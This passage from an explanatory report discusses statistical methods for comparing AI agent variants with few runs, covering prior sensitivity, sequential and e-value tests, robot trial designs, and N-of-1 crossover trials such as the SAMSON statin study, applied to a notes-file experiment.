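| 80% no difference, otherwise uniform | 42% | 19 points | $270 |
| 80% no difference, otherwise log-odds prior | 26% | 6 points | $810 |
| Bell curve centred on zero | 62% | 1.5 points | $3,400 |
| Bell curve centred on −2 points | 46% | −0.5 points | never worth it |

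The objection is correct for this experiment. Depending on the prior, the expected benefit ranges from 43 points to slightly below zero, and the last prior reverses the decision even if notes cost nothing. An engineer who reported "a 96% probability that notes help" without naming the prior would mislead colleagues as badly as one who reported a 60-point improvement.

More runs weaken the prior's influence on the estimated rates. If ten runs per arm had produced eight successes against two, the Bayes factor with uniform priors would have been 16, and the sceptic who started at 20% would have reached 80%. But *Intrinsic tests for the equality of two correlated proportions* warns that the prior's influence on the Bayes factor doesn't fade as the sample grows, so it recommends a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with other reasonable priors.

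Bayesians first reply by offering such tables. Readers can find the row closest to their own view and see whether the conclusion depends on it. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) did this for a ranking of 40 agent configurations, varying both the expected size of effects and the prior odds that an effect exists. Rankings built from many results can stay the same under such changes. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) similarly reports that a few outputs per prompt are enough for a usable posterior over a whole benchmark, without making it more sensitive to the prior. Ten runs of a single task provide no such protection against the choice of prior, so the table mainly shows how much remains undecided.

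Another reply is to choose a sceptical prior on purpose. If someone who gave notes a 20% chance of mattering ends up at 95%, less sceptical readers should be convinced too. The perfect split is enough to bring the sceptic to 95% with uniform priors on the rates, but not with the log-odds prior. The 4–1 result is not enough with either.

Luettgau and colleagues argue that a stated prior is better than a hidden one because other researchers can criticise it. They consider a uniform prior often indefensible, since evaluators usually know roughly how hard a benchmark is and how similar models performed. Bowyer and colleagues instead use uniform priors throughout, so that the error bars reflect only the benchmark results. They warn that an informative prior can be arbitrary and introduce bias. A uniform prior is a reasonable default for a single agent's success rate, but a poor one for the difference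 between two versions of the same agent, because it implies that huge differences are normal.

The most persuasive prior would come from a record of past ablations. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which presents another Bayesian method for evaluating language models, also allows a prior built from earlier evidence. The closest published record for the notes file concerns context files. Besides the 2.4-point gain from developers' files, Gloaguen and colleagues found that agent-written files lowered success by 0.5 points on average on one benchmark and by 2 points on another. Khatri put the effect of context files below 10 points in either direction for Claude and below 15 for Codex. On four tasks that Codex passed only some of the time, it succeeded in 58% of runs without a context file and in 42% with either kind of file.

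These results support a prior with most of its weight near zero, but not one as narrow as the bell curves in the table. The average effect over 138 tasks can be close to zero even if the effect on particular tasks is large, and the engineer is asking about one task. Context files also do a different job from notes files. Khatri looked at runs that narrowly failed and found that the agents lacked engineering skill, not knowledge of the repository, so a file describing the repository could do little to help. A notes file is meant to stop an agent from repeating its own mistakes, so it might help where a context file can't.

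A team can build a better prior from its own experiments if it keeps a record of the failures as well as the successes. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), for example, records early leads that disappeared on new tasks. The engineer should also write the prior down before the runs begin, because anyone choosing it afterwards could pick whichever row of the table gives the answer they want.

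## The case for deciding after each result whether to run more

Advocates of sequential designs object to fixing the number of runs in advance. If the first few results settle the question, the remaining runs waste money, and if the planned runs don't settle it, the engineer should be able to add more. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid when the engineer decides this way, because they control the rate of false positives only if the experimenter tests the data once.

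### How repeated looks produce false positives

After five cycles of the notes-file experiment, Fisher's one-sided p-value is 0.103. If the engineer runs a sixth cycle and only the run with notes succeeds, the score becomes five of six against one of six, and the p-value falls to 0.040. But even if the file does nothing and both arms succeed half the time, one cycle in four will have this result. If the p-value is still too high after the sixth cycle, the engineer can run a seventh. A p-value of 0.040 is correct for an experiment with six planned cycles and one test, but not for one that continues until the p-value is low enough.

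*Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) calculated how fast the errors build up. The table shows how often an experimenter who tests at the 5% level after every observation will find a "significant" result when there is no effect. The figures for bell-curve measurements come from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978). Those for 10 or more pass/fail results come from *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014), which simulated the 1969 table.

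| Number of tests | Bell-curve measurements | Pass/fail results |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 19% | 5.7% |
| 50 | 32% | 17% |
| 100 | 37% | 23% |

An experimenter who can keep testing indefinitely is certain to find a significant result eventually. The pass/fail column assumes a 50% success rate, which also covers paired comparisons, because two arms that don't differ should each win half of the pairs in which only one succeeds. The column's figures start at zero because five pass/fail results are too few for a two-sided test to reach 0.05. Checking early is therefore almost harmless when an engineer counts successes, but testing graded scores after every cycle exceeds the 5% limit by the second test.

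### Wald's test

Sequential testing began in wartime factories. Armitage (2013), in *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, recalls inspecting batches of products such as fuses. Inspectors saved effort by testing a small sample first and taking more only if the result was unclear. Abraham Wald turned this idea into a general theory, which circulated in confidence before he published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

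Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two specific hypotheses. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether an agent's success rate is 70% or 30%, with at most about a 5% chance of error either way. The test has three steps:

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After a success, multiply the ratio by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. After a failure, multiply it by 3/7.
3. Choose 70% if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, choose 30% if it falls to 1/19, and otherwise do another run.

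A success and a failure cancel out, so only the difference between their totals matters. A lead of three successes gives a ratio of 12.7, which is below the threshold of 19, and a lead of four gives 29.6. The engineer stops when either total leads the other by four. Because 29.6 is well above 19, the actual error rate is only 3.3%.

If the true rate is 70% or 30%, the test takes about nine runs on average. A test with a fixed number of runs would need 19 for the same error rate. If the true rate is 50%, the test takes 16 runs on average and then picks either 70% or 30%, both of which are wrong. The number of runs also varies a lot. With a true rate of 70%, 28% of experiments are still undecided after ten runs.

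In the notes-file experiment, after five runs each, the arm with notes is ahead by three and the arm without notes is behind by three. Neither arm can reach a verdict before its sixth run.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that when one of the two hypotheses is true, no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than Wald's test. Their proof doesn't cover true rates between the two hypotheses. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that medical researchers rarely adopted Wald's test because it has no upper limit on the number of patients. The lack of a limit is also a problem for an engineer with a fixed budget.

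*AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's sequential test to check whether an update has made an agent worse. In its example, a fixed test needs 109 runs to tell a 90% success rate from an 80% one. The paper gives the sequential test's average as 52 runs if the agent is still at 90% and 34 if it has dropped to 80%. The second figure is too low, since Wald's formula gives about 54 runs in both cases. That is about half as many runs as the fixed test needs, but still far more than most developers of long-running agents can carry out.

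Early stopping also distorts the observed success rate. If the true rate is 70%, 24% of experiments stop after four straight successes, and an engineer reporting the raw result from one of these would claim a rate of 100%.

### Looking at planned intervals

An experimenter who decides after each run whether to do another has to wait for one run to finish before starting the next, which can take months when each run lasts weeks. A group-sequential design is a compromise in which the experimenter does the runs in batches, tests after each batch, and uses stricter thresholds to account for the repeated tests.

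Pocock developed such a design because cancer researchers were already checking their results informally. Of 40 trials in a survey, 33 had analysed results before the end, and most had no rule for when to stop. Pocock's method uses the same p-value threshold at every look. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, the threshold is 0.029 for two looks, 0.016 for five and 0.011 for ten. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock reanalysed as if it had five planned looks, tumours shrank in 31 of 59 patients on three drugs and 23 of 67 on two. The final p-value was about 0.04, which is below the 0.05 threshold for a single test but above the 0.016 threshold for five looks.

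O'Brien and Fleming's method makes the first threshold very strict and relaxes the later ones, leaving the last close to 5%. A kidney-treatment trial planned in *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* used thresholds of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37% at its three analyses. The option to stop early raised the planned number of patients only from 546 to 560. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports a similarly small increase for pass/fail results, where one early look raised the maximum sample from 500 to at most 519. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*, report that most trial statisticians favoured such strict early thresholds by about 2000.

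The savings are smaller in agent experiments. Suppose an engineer applies Fisher's two-sided test to the earlier design of 12 runs per arm, with true success rates of 80% and 20%, and adds a test after six runs per arm. With Pocock's threshold, the experiment stops there if the success counts are 6–0, 6–1 or 5–0, which happens 27% of the time. With O'Brien and Fleming's threshold of about 0.5%, it stops there only if they are 6–0, which happens 7% of the time. Pocock's method therefore saves about three of the 24 runs on average, but it also makes the final test stricter, so the engineer is more likely to miss the difference.

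### Betting on discordant pairs

E-values let an engineer check the results at any time without planning the number of checks. The method treats the experiment as a series of bets. The engineer starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth on the notes arm winning each discordant pair. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. Cycles in which both arms succeed or both fail leave it unchanged. If the wealth reaches 20, the engineer declares that notes help.

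If the notes file makes no difference, wins and losses are equally likely and the bets are fair, since the average of 1 + λ and 1 − λ is 1. A bettor who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets finishes with at most 1 on average, whatever rule they use for stopping. If the wealth reached 20 more than 5% of the time, stopping there would give an average above 1. The false-positive rate is therefore at most 5%, however often the engineer looks. The wealth is an e-value, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true.

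The fraction λ determines how quickly evidence builds up and how much a setback costs:

| Amount staked | Straight wins needed | Effect of one loss | Wealth after the notes file's three wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (λ = 1) | 5 | wealth falls to zero for good | 8 |
| Half (λ = 0.5) | 8 | wealth halves, so 10 wins are needed | 3.4 |

Neither bet reaches 20 in the notes-file experiment. The wealth of 8 is the reciprocal of the sign test's one-sided p-value, 1/8, so after three straight wins, staking everything gives as much evidence as the sign test. Staking half gives less evidence, but a loss doesn't reduce the wealth to zero.

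If the true success rates are 80% and 20%, the notes arm wins 94% of discordant pairs. An engineer who stakes everything reaches a verdict for notes 74% of the time, and the experiment lasts 6.5 cycles on average. An engineer who stakes half is certain to reach a verdict eventually, but needs about 14 cycles on average. The fixed design takes 12 cycles and would miss the difference 19% of the time.

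### Agents that modify themselves

Repeated looks are a greater danger when an agent tests its own changes automatically. In such systems, a language model proposes a change to the agent's prompt or code, and the system usually keeps it if the score on a small set of questions goes up. After hundreds of proposals, many of the changes it has kept may be lucky ones. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, replaced this rule with the half-stake bet:

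1. A language model proposes one change to the agent's prompt.
2. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and the method ignores any question that both get right or both get wrong.
3. The wealth rises by half when only the new version is right and falls by half when only the old one is.
4. The system accepts the change once the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the questions run out first.

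ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models, mostly with school mathematics questions, using up to 40 questions for each decision and another 120 fresh ones to check whether accepted changes had helped. In the first set of experiments, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. The usual rule accepted about three changes per session, and 30% to 42% of them did not improve results on the fresh questions. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction.

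In the second set, no large improvement was available and the models answered with some randomness. The usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per session, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement. Under that rule, the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points. PACE accepted fewer than one change per session on average.

Most of this benefit came from requiring evidence at all, since an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well in the first set and nearly as well in the second. Stopping early let PACE use about 18% fewer evaluations in the first set than the usual rule, which ran no test. When the harmful instruction was milder and there was less to gain, PACE gained 14 points, compared with 18 for the usual rule.

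PACE's guarantee applies to each proposed change separately. If an agent tests 20 useless changes, it can accept up to one on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of accepting at least one can be as high as 64%. The proof also doesn't account for how earlier results on the same questions influence later proposals.

*SGM* (2025) offers a stronger guarantee by dividing one error budget among all the changes, which limits the chance of accepting even one useless change in the whole session. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) likewise gives each new change a smaller share of the budget. Each change then needs stronger evidence. A change with a 1% share must bring the wealth to 100, which takes 12 straight wins at half stakes instead of eight. ZayxShawn tried a different correction for multiple testing and found it so strict that it sometimes missed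 the planted improvement.

### Robot trials

Robotics researchers face nearly the same problem as developers of long-running agents. They typically compare two control programs with 10 to 60 attempts each, because somebody has to reset the scene after every attempt. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test designed for experiments of this size.

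The experimenter chooses a maximum number of attempts and a false-positive rate. STEP spreads that rate evenly over the attempts, so with a 5% rate and a maximum of 50 attempts, each attempt adds 0.1% to the error allowed so far. For every score possible after each attempt, a computer calculates how likely that score is if the two programs are equally good. It then marks as many scores for stopping as the error allowed so far permits. The experimenter has the full list of stopping scores before the first attempt.

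| Comparison | Success rates over all attempts | Attempts available per arm | Attempts per arm when STEP stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less or more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, with unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with more or fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | no verdict |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two different programs | 68% and 76% | 100 | no verdict |

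STEP would have saved well over half the attempts in the first two comparisons but none in the last two, for which Snyder and colleagues estimate that a confident verdict would need a maximum of about 500 attempts per arm. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient ways to evaluate language models, reports that sequential methods also save a lot on benchmarks when one model is clearly better, but may need almost every question when two models are close.

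The paper's reported saving of up to 32% is relative to other sequential tests, not to a fixed design. Across three simulated tasks, STEP needed a total of 392 attempts per arm, while two other sequential tests needed 554 and 578. Most of that saving came from a task on which the success rates were 0% and 3%. On the towel and spill tasks, the other tests needed about as many attempts as STEP. An engineer who expects a large difference can therefore use whichever valid test is simplest.

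STEP gets its extra power from fixing the maximum number of attempts. A test based on e-values remains valid however long the experiment continues, so it reserves some of its permitted error for attempts that a small experiment will never reach.

### Graded progress instead of pass or fail

STEP's successor uses more of the information in each attempt. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduce N-SCORE, which extends the betting method to scores between 0 and 1. After each pair of attempts, it multiplies the wealth by

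1 + λ × (new score − old score).

With pass/fail results, this is the same bet as before. N-SCORE also adjusts λ as results arrive, which is valid as long as the stake for each pair depends only on earlier pairs.

The researchers reanalysed a large study that compared two ways of training robots on long tasks. The study had graded each attempt on a scale with six to eight levels, based on how many subtasks the robot finished.

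| Total attempts, five tasks, both arms | Fixed design | STEP, pass/fail | N-SCORE, graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Physical robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

On a physical apple-cutting task, 29 attempts per arm were enough to reach a verdict with graded scores, while 50 were not enough with pass/fail results. One simulated task and one physical task remained undecided even with graded scores. On the physical robots, an older betting test given the same scores did slightly better, with 260 attempts, than the new method, N-SCORE, so the savings came more from the grading than from the method.

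Graded scores break ties here, as they do in a permutation test, but they can take more cycles to reach a conclusion when scores are close together. If the arm with notes scores 20 points higher in a cycle, the wealth is multiplied by only 1.2, even when the engineer stakes everything. Reaching a wealth of 20 takes 17 such cycles, compared with five if the arm with notes passed and the other failed every time.

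Grading also changes the question from which agent succeeds more often to which makes more progress on average. An agent that reliably finishes 90% of a program could score higher than one that finishes the whole program half the time and otherwise makes no progress, even though an engineer who needs finished programs would prefer the second.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, extends the method to comparisons of more than two arms. It limits the chance of any mistake in the ranking and directs new attempts to the arms that are hardest to separate. This needed up to 50% fewer attempts than dividing the permitted error equally among all pairs of arms. Arms with similar performance still took many attempts to separate. In one comparison of seven robot programs, 5,106 attempts were enough to identify the two worst but not to rank the other five.

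### Do Bayesians need a correction?

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) favours Bayesian methods for deciding how many outputs to collect from a language model, largely because a posterior doesn't depend on why the experimenter stopped. It warns that this argument depends on the statistical model being right, and that choosing test items based on earlier results, or a change in the model partway through, may undermine it.

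Statisticians were already arguing about this in 1963, when the Bayesian Frank Anscombe reviewed Armitage's book on sequential trials and called sequential analysis "a hoax". Anscombe thought experimenters should stop or continue as they liked, because only the results that occurred matter, not those that might have. Armitage replied that asking researchers to put numbers on vague prior beliefs would not necessarily improve scientific communication.

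Suppose an engineer starts by treating every possible win rate for the notes arm among discordant pairs as equally likely, and plans to stop once the probability that notes help reaches 95%. Four straight wins would meet that threshold, as would six wins in seven. If the notes have no effect, the engineer has an 11% chance of stopping within ten discordant pairs and declaring a benefit. Checking only once, after the tenth pair, would reduce that chance to 5.5%.

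Bayesians reply that the 95% is meant to describe how often verdicts are right, not to limit this kind of error. If the engineer tested many changes whose true effects followed the prior, at least 95% of the verdicts in favor of a change would be right, whatever the stopping rule. This is correct, but the uniform prior gives zero probability to a file having exactly no effect. An engineer who thinks many changes are useless is therefore using the wrong prior, and repeated looks make that mistake more harmful.

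Giving "no difference" its own probability largely settles the dispute for matched runs. With the same uniform prior if the arms differ, the Bayes factor after *n* straight wins is 2ⁿ/(*n* + 1). It is 2 after the notes file's three wins, 16 after seven and about 28 after eight. If the file makes no difference, the Bayes factor has an expected value of 1, so it is an e-value. An engineer who stops when it reaches 20 has a false-positive rate of at most 5% without any correction, and needs eight straight wins to get there, the same number as with the half-stake bet.

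The Bayes factor of 3.1 calculated earlier from the two arms' totals has a weaker guarantee. If there is no difference between the arms, they share an unknown success rate, and the 5% limit on false positives holds only on average over the prior for that rate. An engineer who wants to check the results after every cycle and still limit false positives should therefore use the discordant pairs rather than the totals.

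### What is left to save in five cycles

Sequential designs save runs by ending long experiments early, so they help little when an engineer can run only five cycles. Staking everything reaches 20 only if the notes arm wins all five cycles, which saves none of them. Staking half reaches at most 7.6. Wald's test on a single arm can stop after four runs at the earliest. If the true rate is 70%, it stops then 25% of the time, saving an average of a quarter of a run.

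The engineer can still stop when a significant result is no longer possible. After four cycles, the notes arm had three successes and the other arm had one. The best possible final score was 4–1, which is not significant in Fisher's test, so an engineer who cared only about significance could have skipped the fifth cycle and saved $502 at the lower MirrorCode price or $5,200 at the higher one. Stopping for this reason needs no statistical correction, because it can't create a false positive. A Bayesian might still have paid for the fifth cycle's two runs, which raised the probability that notes help from 90% to 96% under uniform priors.

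## The case for repeated crossover, from trials in single patients

Advocates of repeated crossover care more about the timing of runs than their number. They switch between the arms in random order so that anything that changes slowly affects both arms about equally. The five cycles of the notes-file experiment follow this design, which doctors developed to find out whether a treatment works for an individual patient.

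### Randomised trials in one patient

Doctors often try one treatment after another on the same patient. Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues (1986), in *Determining Optimal Therapy*, warned that this practice is very prone to bias. The patient may improve because the illness was passing anyway, or may report an improvement to please the doctor. But many disorders have no large trials, and the average result of a large trial may not apply to a particular patient. The McMaster University researchers therefore proposed a randomised trial with a single participant. According to a history in the James Lind Library, they also named the design the N-of-1 trial.

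*A clinician's guide for conducting randomized trials in individual patients* describes the standard form of these trials. The patient goes through pairs of treatment periods, called cycles, taking the drug in one period of each pair and a matching placebo in the other, in random order. The trial is blinded: neither the patient nor the doctor knows which period is which, so their expectations can't favour the drug.

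Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, trace the idea behind N-of-1 trials to a 1905 study that gave patients in an asylum different sleeping drugs on different nights, with untreated nights in between. That study didn't randomise the order of treatments. Its data later appeared in the paper that introduced the t-test. They also count Fisher's tea-tasting experiment as a forerunner, because it tested one person repeatedly in random order.

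The design suits only some illnesses. According to Schmid and Yang (2022), in *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, the illness must be long-lasting and stable, the treatment must start working and wear off quickly, and the outcome must return to its starting level after each period. An infection is unsuitable because if the first drug cures it, the second has nothing left to treat.

Most trials also need a washout, a gap that lets the effect of one treatment fade before the next begins. If stopping treatment would be unsafe, the patient can switch immediately and the researchers can ignore the first measurements of each period. For example, Schmid and Yang left out the first weekly score from each eight-week period in a trial of two diets for children with bowel disease.

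### The SAMSON statin trial

Statins reduce cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, but many patients stop taking them because of side effects. Yet blinded trials with more than 80,000 participants found no more symptoms with statins than with a placebo. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes SAMSON, a trial that investigated this discrepancy.

Sixty people who had given up statins because of symptoms that began within two weeks of starting took part in the trial. Each participant received 12 bottles, one for each month. Four contained a statin, four identical placebo tablets, and four were empty. A statistician fixed the random order in advance and kept it from everyone else in the trial. Participants rated their symptoms every day from 0 to 100 in a phone app. If the symptoms became intolerable, they could stop that month's tablets early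 and then continue with the next bottle.

| Type of month | Average symptom score | 95% confidence interval | Months in which the participant stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 | – |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 12.1 to 18.7 | 38 of 221 |
| Statin | 16.3 | 13.0 to 19.6 | 46 of 213 |

Symptoms roughly doubled when participants took tablets, but the difference between statin and placebo was small (p = 0.39). About 90% of the increase with statins also occurred with the placebo, so the symptoms were real but came mostly from the act of taking a tablet. Six months after the trial, half of the participants were taking statins again.

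The empty bottles were essential to this finding because, with only statin and placebo months, similar scores could have meant that participants had the same symptoms whether or not they took a tablet. The daily records show that some of them did. Others had almost no symptoms all year, although they had previously found statins intolerable.

Howard and colleagues planned to calculate, for each participant, the share of statin symptoms that the placebo also caused. This failed because it meant dividing by the difference in symptom scores between statin months and months without tablets, which was close to zero or negative for some people. The average ratio was 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62 to 67. The researchers then combined the participants' scores before dividing, and reported both results. Percentage improvements over an agent that scores close to zero can be unreliable for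 the same reason.

*Why Do I Get Side Effects?* (Howard, Wood and Francis, 2022) explains why it is important to fix the schedule in advance. Patients tend to stop a drug when they feel worst, so they would probably have improved anyway, and restart it when they feel well, so they will probably get worse. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, and it makes a harmless drug seem to cause side effects.

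An engineer who edits a prompt after every failure runs the same risk. If the agent succeeds half the time whatever the prompt, half of these useless edits will be followed by a success.

### Analysing the cycles

Each cycle can start with either arm, so *k* cycles have 2ᵏ possible orders. As Araujo and colleagues point out, this is far fewer than if the periods could come in any order. Three cycles allow 8 orders instead of 20. A randomisation test within cycles counts how many of these orders would have produced a difference at least as large as the observed one.

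For pass/fail results, this is the sign test. It gave a one-sided p-value of 1/8 for the notes file, and with five cycles the p-value can't go below 1/32. With graded scores, the test also uses the size of each difference. Suppose the engineer had instead run an experiment in which server load varied greatly from day to day, and had recorded the percentage of tests each run passed.

| Cycle | With notes file | Without notes file | Difference |
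|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 84 | 8 |
| 2 | 61 | 55 | 6 |
| 3 | 78 | 71 | 7 |
| 4 | 85 | 80 | 5 |
| 5 | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| Average | 74.2 | 67.0 | 7.2 |

If the notes file had no effect, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Reversing any of them would lower the average, so only one of the 32 possible combinations of signs gives an average as high as the real one. The p-value is 1/32, or 0.031.

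A block analysis of variance divides the total variation in the scores among its sources. It measures variation by adding up squared distances from an average, and the total is called a sum of squares.

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cycles | 2,085 | 94% |
| Difference between arms | 130 | 6% |
| What remains | 7 | 0.3% |

The test compares the difference between arms only with the variation that remains within cycles. It gives the same result as a t-test on the five differences, with a two-sided p-value of 0.001. A t-test that ignored the cycles would treat the good and bad days as noise and give a p-value of 0.50.

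The value of 0.001 depends on the differences following a bell curve, and five numbers are too few to check that. The randomisation test doesn't need that assumption.

Both tests treat each run as one observation. Researchers often take many measurements within a period, and measurements taken close together tend to be similar (autocorrelation). *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 84% of published medical N-of-1 trials did not account for it. An engineer would make the same mistake by counting 20 checkpoints within one agent run as 20 independent results.

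### Combining several patients

Araujo and colleagues show how to analyse a series of trials using simulated data on 12 asthma patients, who each try two inhaled drugs, A and B, in three cycles. Twelve hours after a dose, one patient could breathe out an average of 348 ml more air in one second with B than with A, and B did better in all three cycles. Even so, a randomisation test on that patient alone could not give a one-sided p-value below 1/8. Across all 12 patients, B did better in 30 of 36 cycles, with an average benefit of 189 ml.

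The right way to combine the patients depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether the drugs differ at all can treat the 36 differences as independent. If the drugs are identical, they are identical for every patient, so the test is valid. But if someone wants to estimate the average benefit for patients in general, the analysis has to allow for the benefit varying from person to person. With *n* patients and *k* cycles each, the variance of the estimated average is

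ψ²/*n* + 2σ²/(*nk*),

where ψ² is the variance of the true benefit between patients and σ² is the variance between measurements within a cycle. A t-test on all 36 differences includes only 11/35, or 31%, of the first term, so its confidence interval is too narrow.

A mixed model estimates both variances and, like the hierarchical models described earlier, moves each patient's estimate towards the common average. The estimated benefit falls from 348 ml to 218 ml for one patient and rises from 50 ml to 163 ml for another. In this example, most of the information about each patient comes from the other 11.

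Repeated crossover in single patients, known as an N-of-1 trial, can mislead when the patients don't represent the intended population. In *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials*, Blackston, Chapple and colleagues (2019) simulated a treatment that did nothing for the intended population but helped a subgroup. When about half of the 30 patients came from that subgroup, N-of-1 trials wrongly showed a benefit for the population 37% to 40% of the time in three of the four settings, and 13% of the time in the noisiest. Ordinary trials, with one measurement per patient, did so 6% to 10% of the time. The N-of-1 design measures each patient more precisely, so it is more likely to detect an effect that exists only in the subgroup. Repeating an agent's runs on unrepresentative tasks creates the same problem.

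When patients are suitable, this precision greatly reduces the number a trial needs. In two of the four settings, N-of-1 trials needed 30 patients to reach 80% power, while an ordinary trial needed 150.

### What one period leaves behind

Random order doesn't remove carryover, the effect of an earlier period on a later one. In *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials*, Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues (2024) report that researchers often disagree about this. They show that the simple difference between the two averages is unbiased if each outcome depends only on the current treatment, the patient's fixed characteristics and chance. With carryover or a trend over time, the analysis needs further assumptions.

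Blackston and colleagues simulated 5,000 three-cycle trials per setting to measure how much carryover distorts the results. The treatment had no direct effect, but it raised the outcome in the following period. For scale, a moderate treatment effect in these simulations was 0.25.

| Carryover into the next period | False positives, N-of-1 trials | False positives, one cycle per patient |
|---|---|---|
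| None | 5% | 5% to 7% |
| 0.05 | 6% to 8% | 6% to 7% |
| 0.10 | 14% to 15% | 9% to 12% |
| 0.15 | 23% to 27% | 15% to 17% |

The errors arise because carryover doesn't affect the two arms equally. After the first cycle, a placebo period follows a treatment period three times in four, while a treatment period follows another one time in four. The placebo therefore gets most of the leftover benefit, which makes a useless treatment look harmful. If the treatment does help, carryover makes its benefit look smaller. In the two easiest settings, the number of patients needed for 80% power rose from 30 to 50 with the largest carryover.

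When Blackston and colleagues tried to correct for carryover by adding a term for the previous treatment to their model, the error rates barely changed. Araujo and colleagues advise against such corrections and recommend an adequate washout instead. They object that the usual correction unrealistically assumes a drug leaves the same effect behind whether the patient switches to the other drug or takes the same one again. Schmid and Yang add that a single trial with few switches has too little data to estimate carryover.

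Some effects last too long for a washout to be practical. Liang and Recht (2023), in *Randomization Inference When N Equals One*, choose the treatment at random every day and estimate the lasting effects directly. They assume that each day's outcome is the sum of the effects of that day's treatment and all earlier ones, plus other influences that don't depend on the random choices. To estimate a drug's effect two days later, they compare outcomes two days after the patient took drug A with outcomes two days after the patient took drug B. The effects of the other days' treatments average out because each day's treatment is chosen independently.

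In their example, one drug is twice as strong as the other, and the effects of both halve each day. In simulated 35-day trials, daily switching estimated the immediate difference slightly more precisely than a standard design with five-day gaps. But the estimate still varied from trial to trial by about as much as the difference itself. Their confidence intervals are also valid only for long series. *Experimental Design When N Equals One* (Guo and Liang, 2026) later calculated how often to switch. If effects last for five periods, switching about every six periods is the best design for measuring their total. This result also applies to long series, so neither method can make up for having only ten runs.

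### Checking results during the trial

Patients in long trials want to know how they are doing, which creates the problem of repeated looks described in the previous section. Malenica, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials*, simulated trials of a treatment with no effect, with ten measurements in each treatment period. When they applied a t-test after every period, 60% of the trials had produced a false positive by the sixth test. With independent measurements, six looks would produce a false positive in only about 15% of trials, so the measurements within a period were probably also autocorrelated.

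Their solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that should all contain the true average effect in 95% of trials, so the researcher can stop at any time. In simulated trials with a large effect, the intervals excluded zero after about 32 periods on average. The 95% guarantee is only approximate, though it becomes more accurate as the trial gets longer. An engineer with ten runs would do better to use the bets on discordant pairs, whose guarantee is exact from the first cycle.

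### From patients to agents

None of these medical and statistical papers is about AI agents, so the comparison below is an untested inference from how the design works.

| Trial in one patient | Agent experiment |
|---|---|
| Patient with a stable illness | One task in a fixed environment |
| Treatment period | One run |
| Washout | Full reset to a clean copy |
| Carryover | Saved memory, caches, shared accounts |
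| Change in the illness over time | Provider updates, server load |
| Blinding | Graders who don't know the arm |

Tasks suit repeated crossover very well. Unlike a patient, a task doesn't recover or get tired, and a full reset returns it exactly to its starting state. But it is hard to make the reset complete. Deleting the working folder is not enough if the agent has saved memories in its provider's account, uploaded files to a shared server or used up a daily limit on web searches.

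Leftovers that only one arm produces are the most dangerous. If every run leaves downloaded software behind, the second run in each cycle will be faster whichever arm it belongs to, and the random order will balance this out on average. But a notes file that survives the reset will mostly help the runs that are supposed to have no notes. The engineer could check for leftovers by comparing each run's starting files with the original copy.

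Cycles help most when conditions change over time. If a provider replaces the model after the second cycle, each of the five comparisons is still fair, although the average now covers two models. An update between the two runs of a cycle spoils only that cycle.

The agent can't be blinded as a patient can, because it has to know whether it has a notes file. Graders don't need to know, so the engineer should delete the file from the finished work before they see it. Whoever decides whether to exclude a run for a technical fault also shouldn't know which arm it was in.

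SAMSON also suggests a third arm, a placebo in which the agent writes notes but the harness never shows them to it. Writing notes makes an agent stop and summarise its work, which might help even if it never reads them again. If the placebo arm did as well as the one with a working notes file, the benefit would come from the writing, and the engineer would not need to store the notes. The extra arm would add five runs.

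### Running the arms side by side

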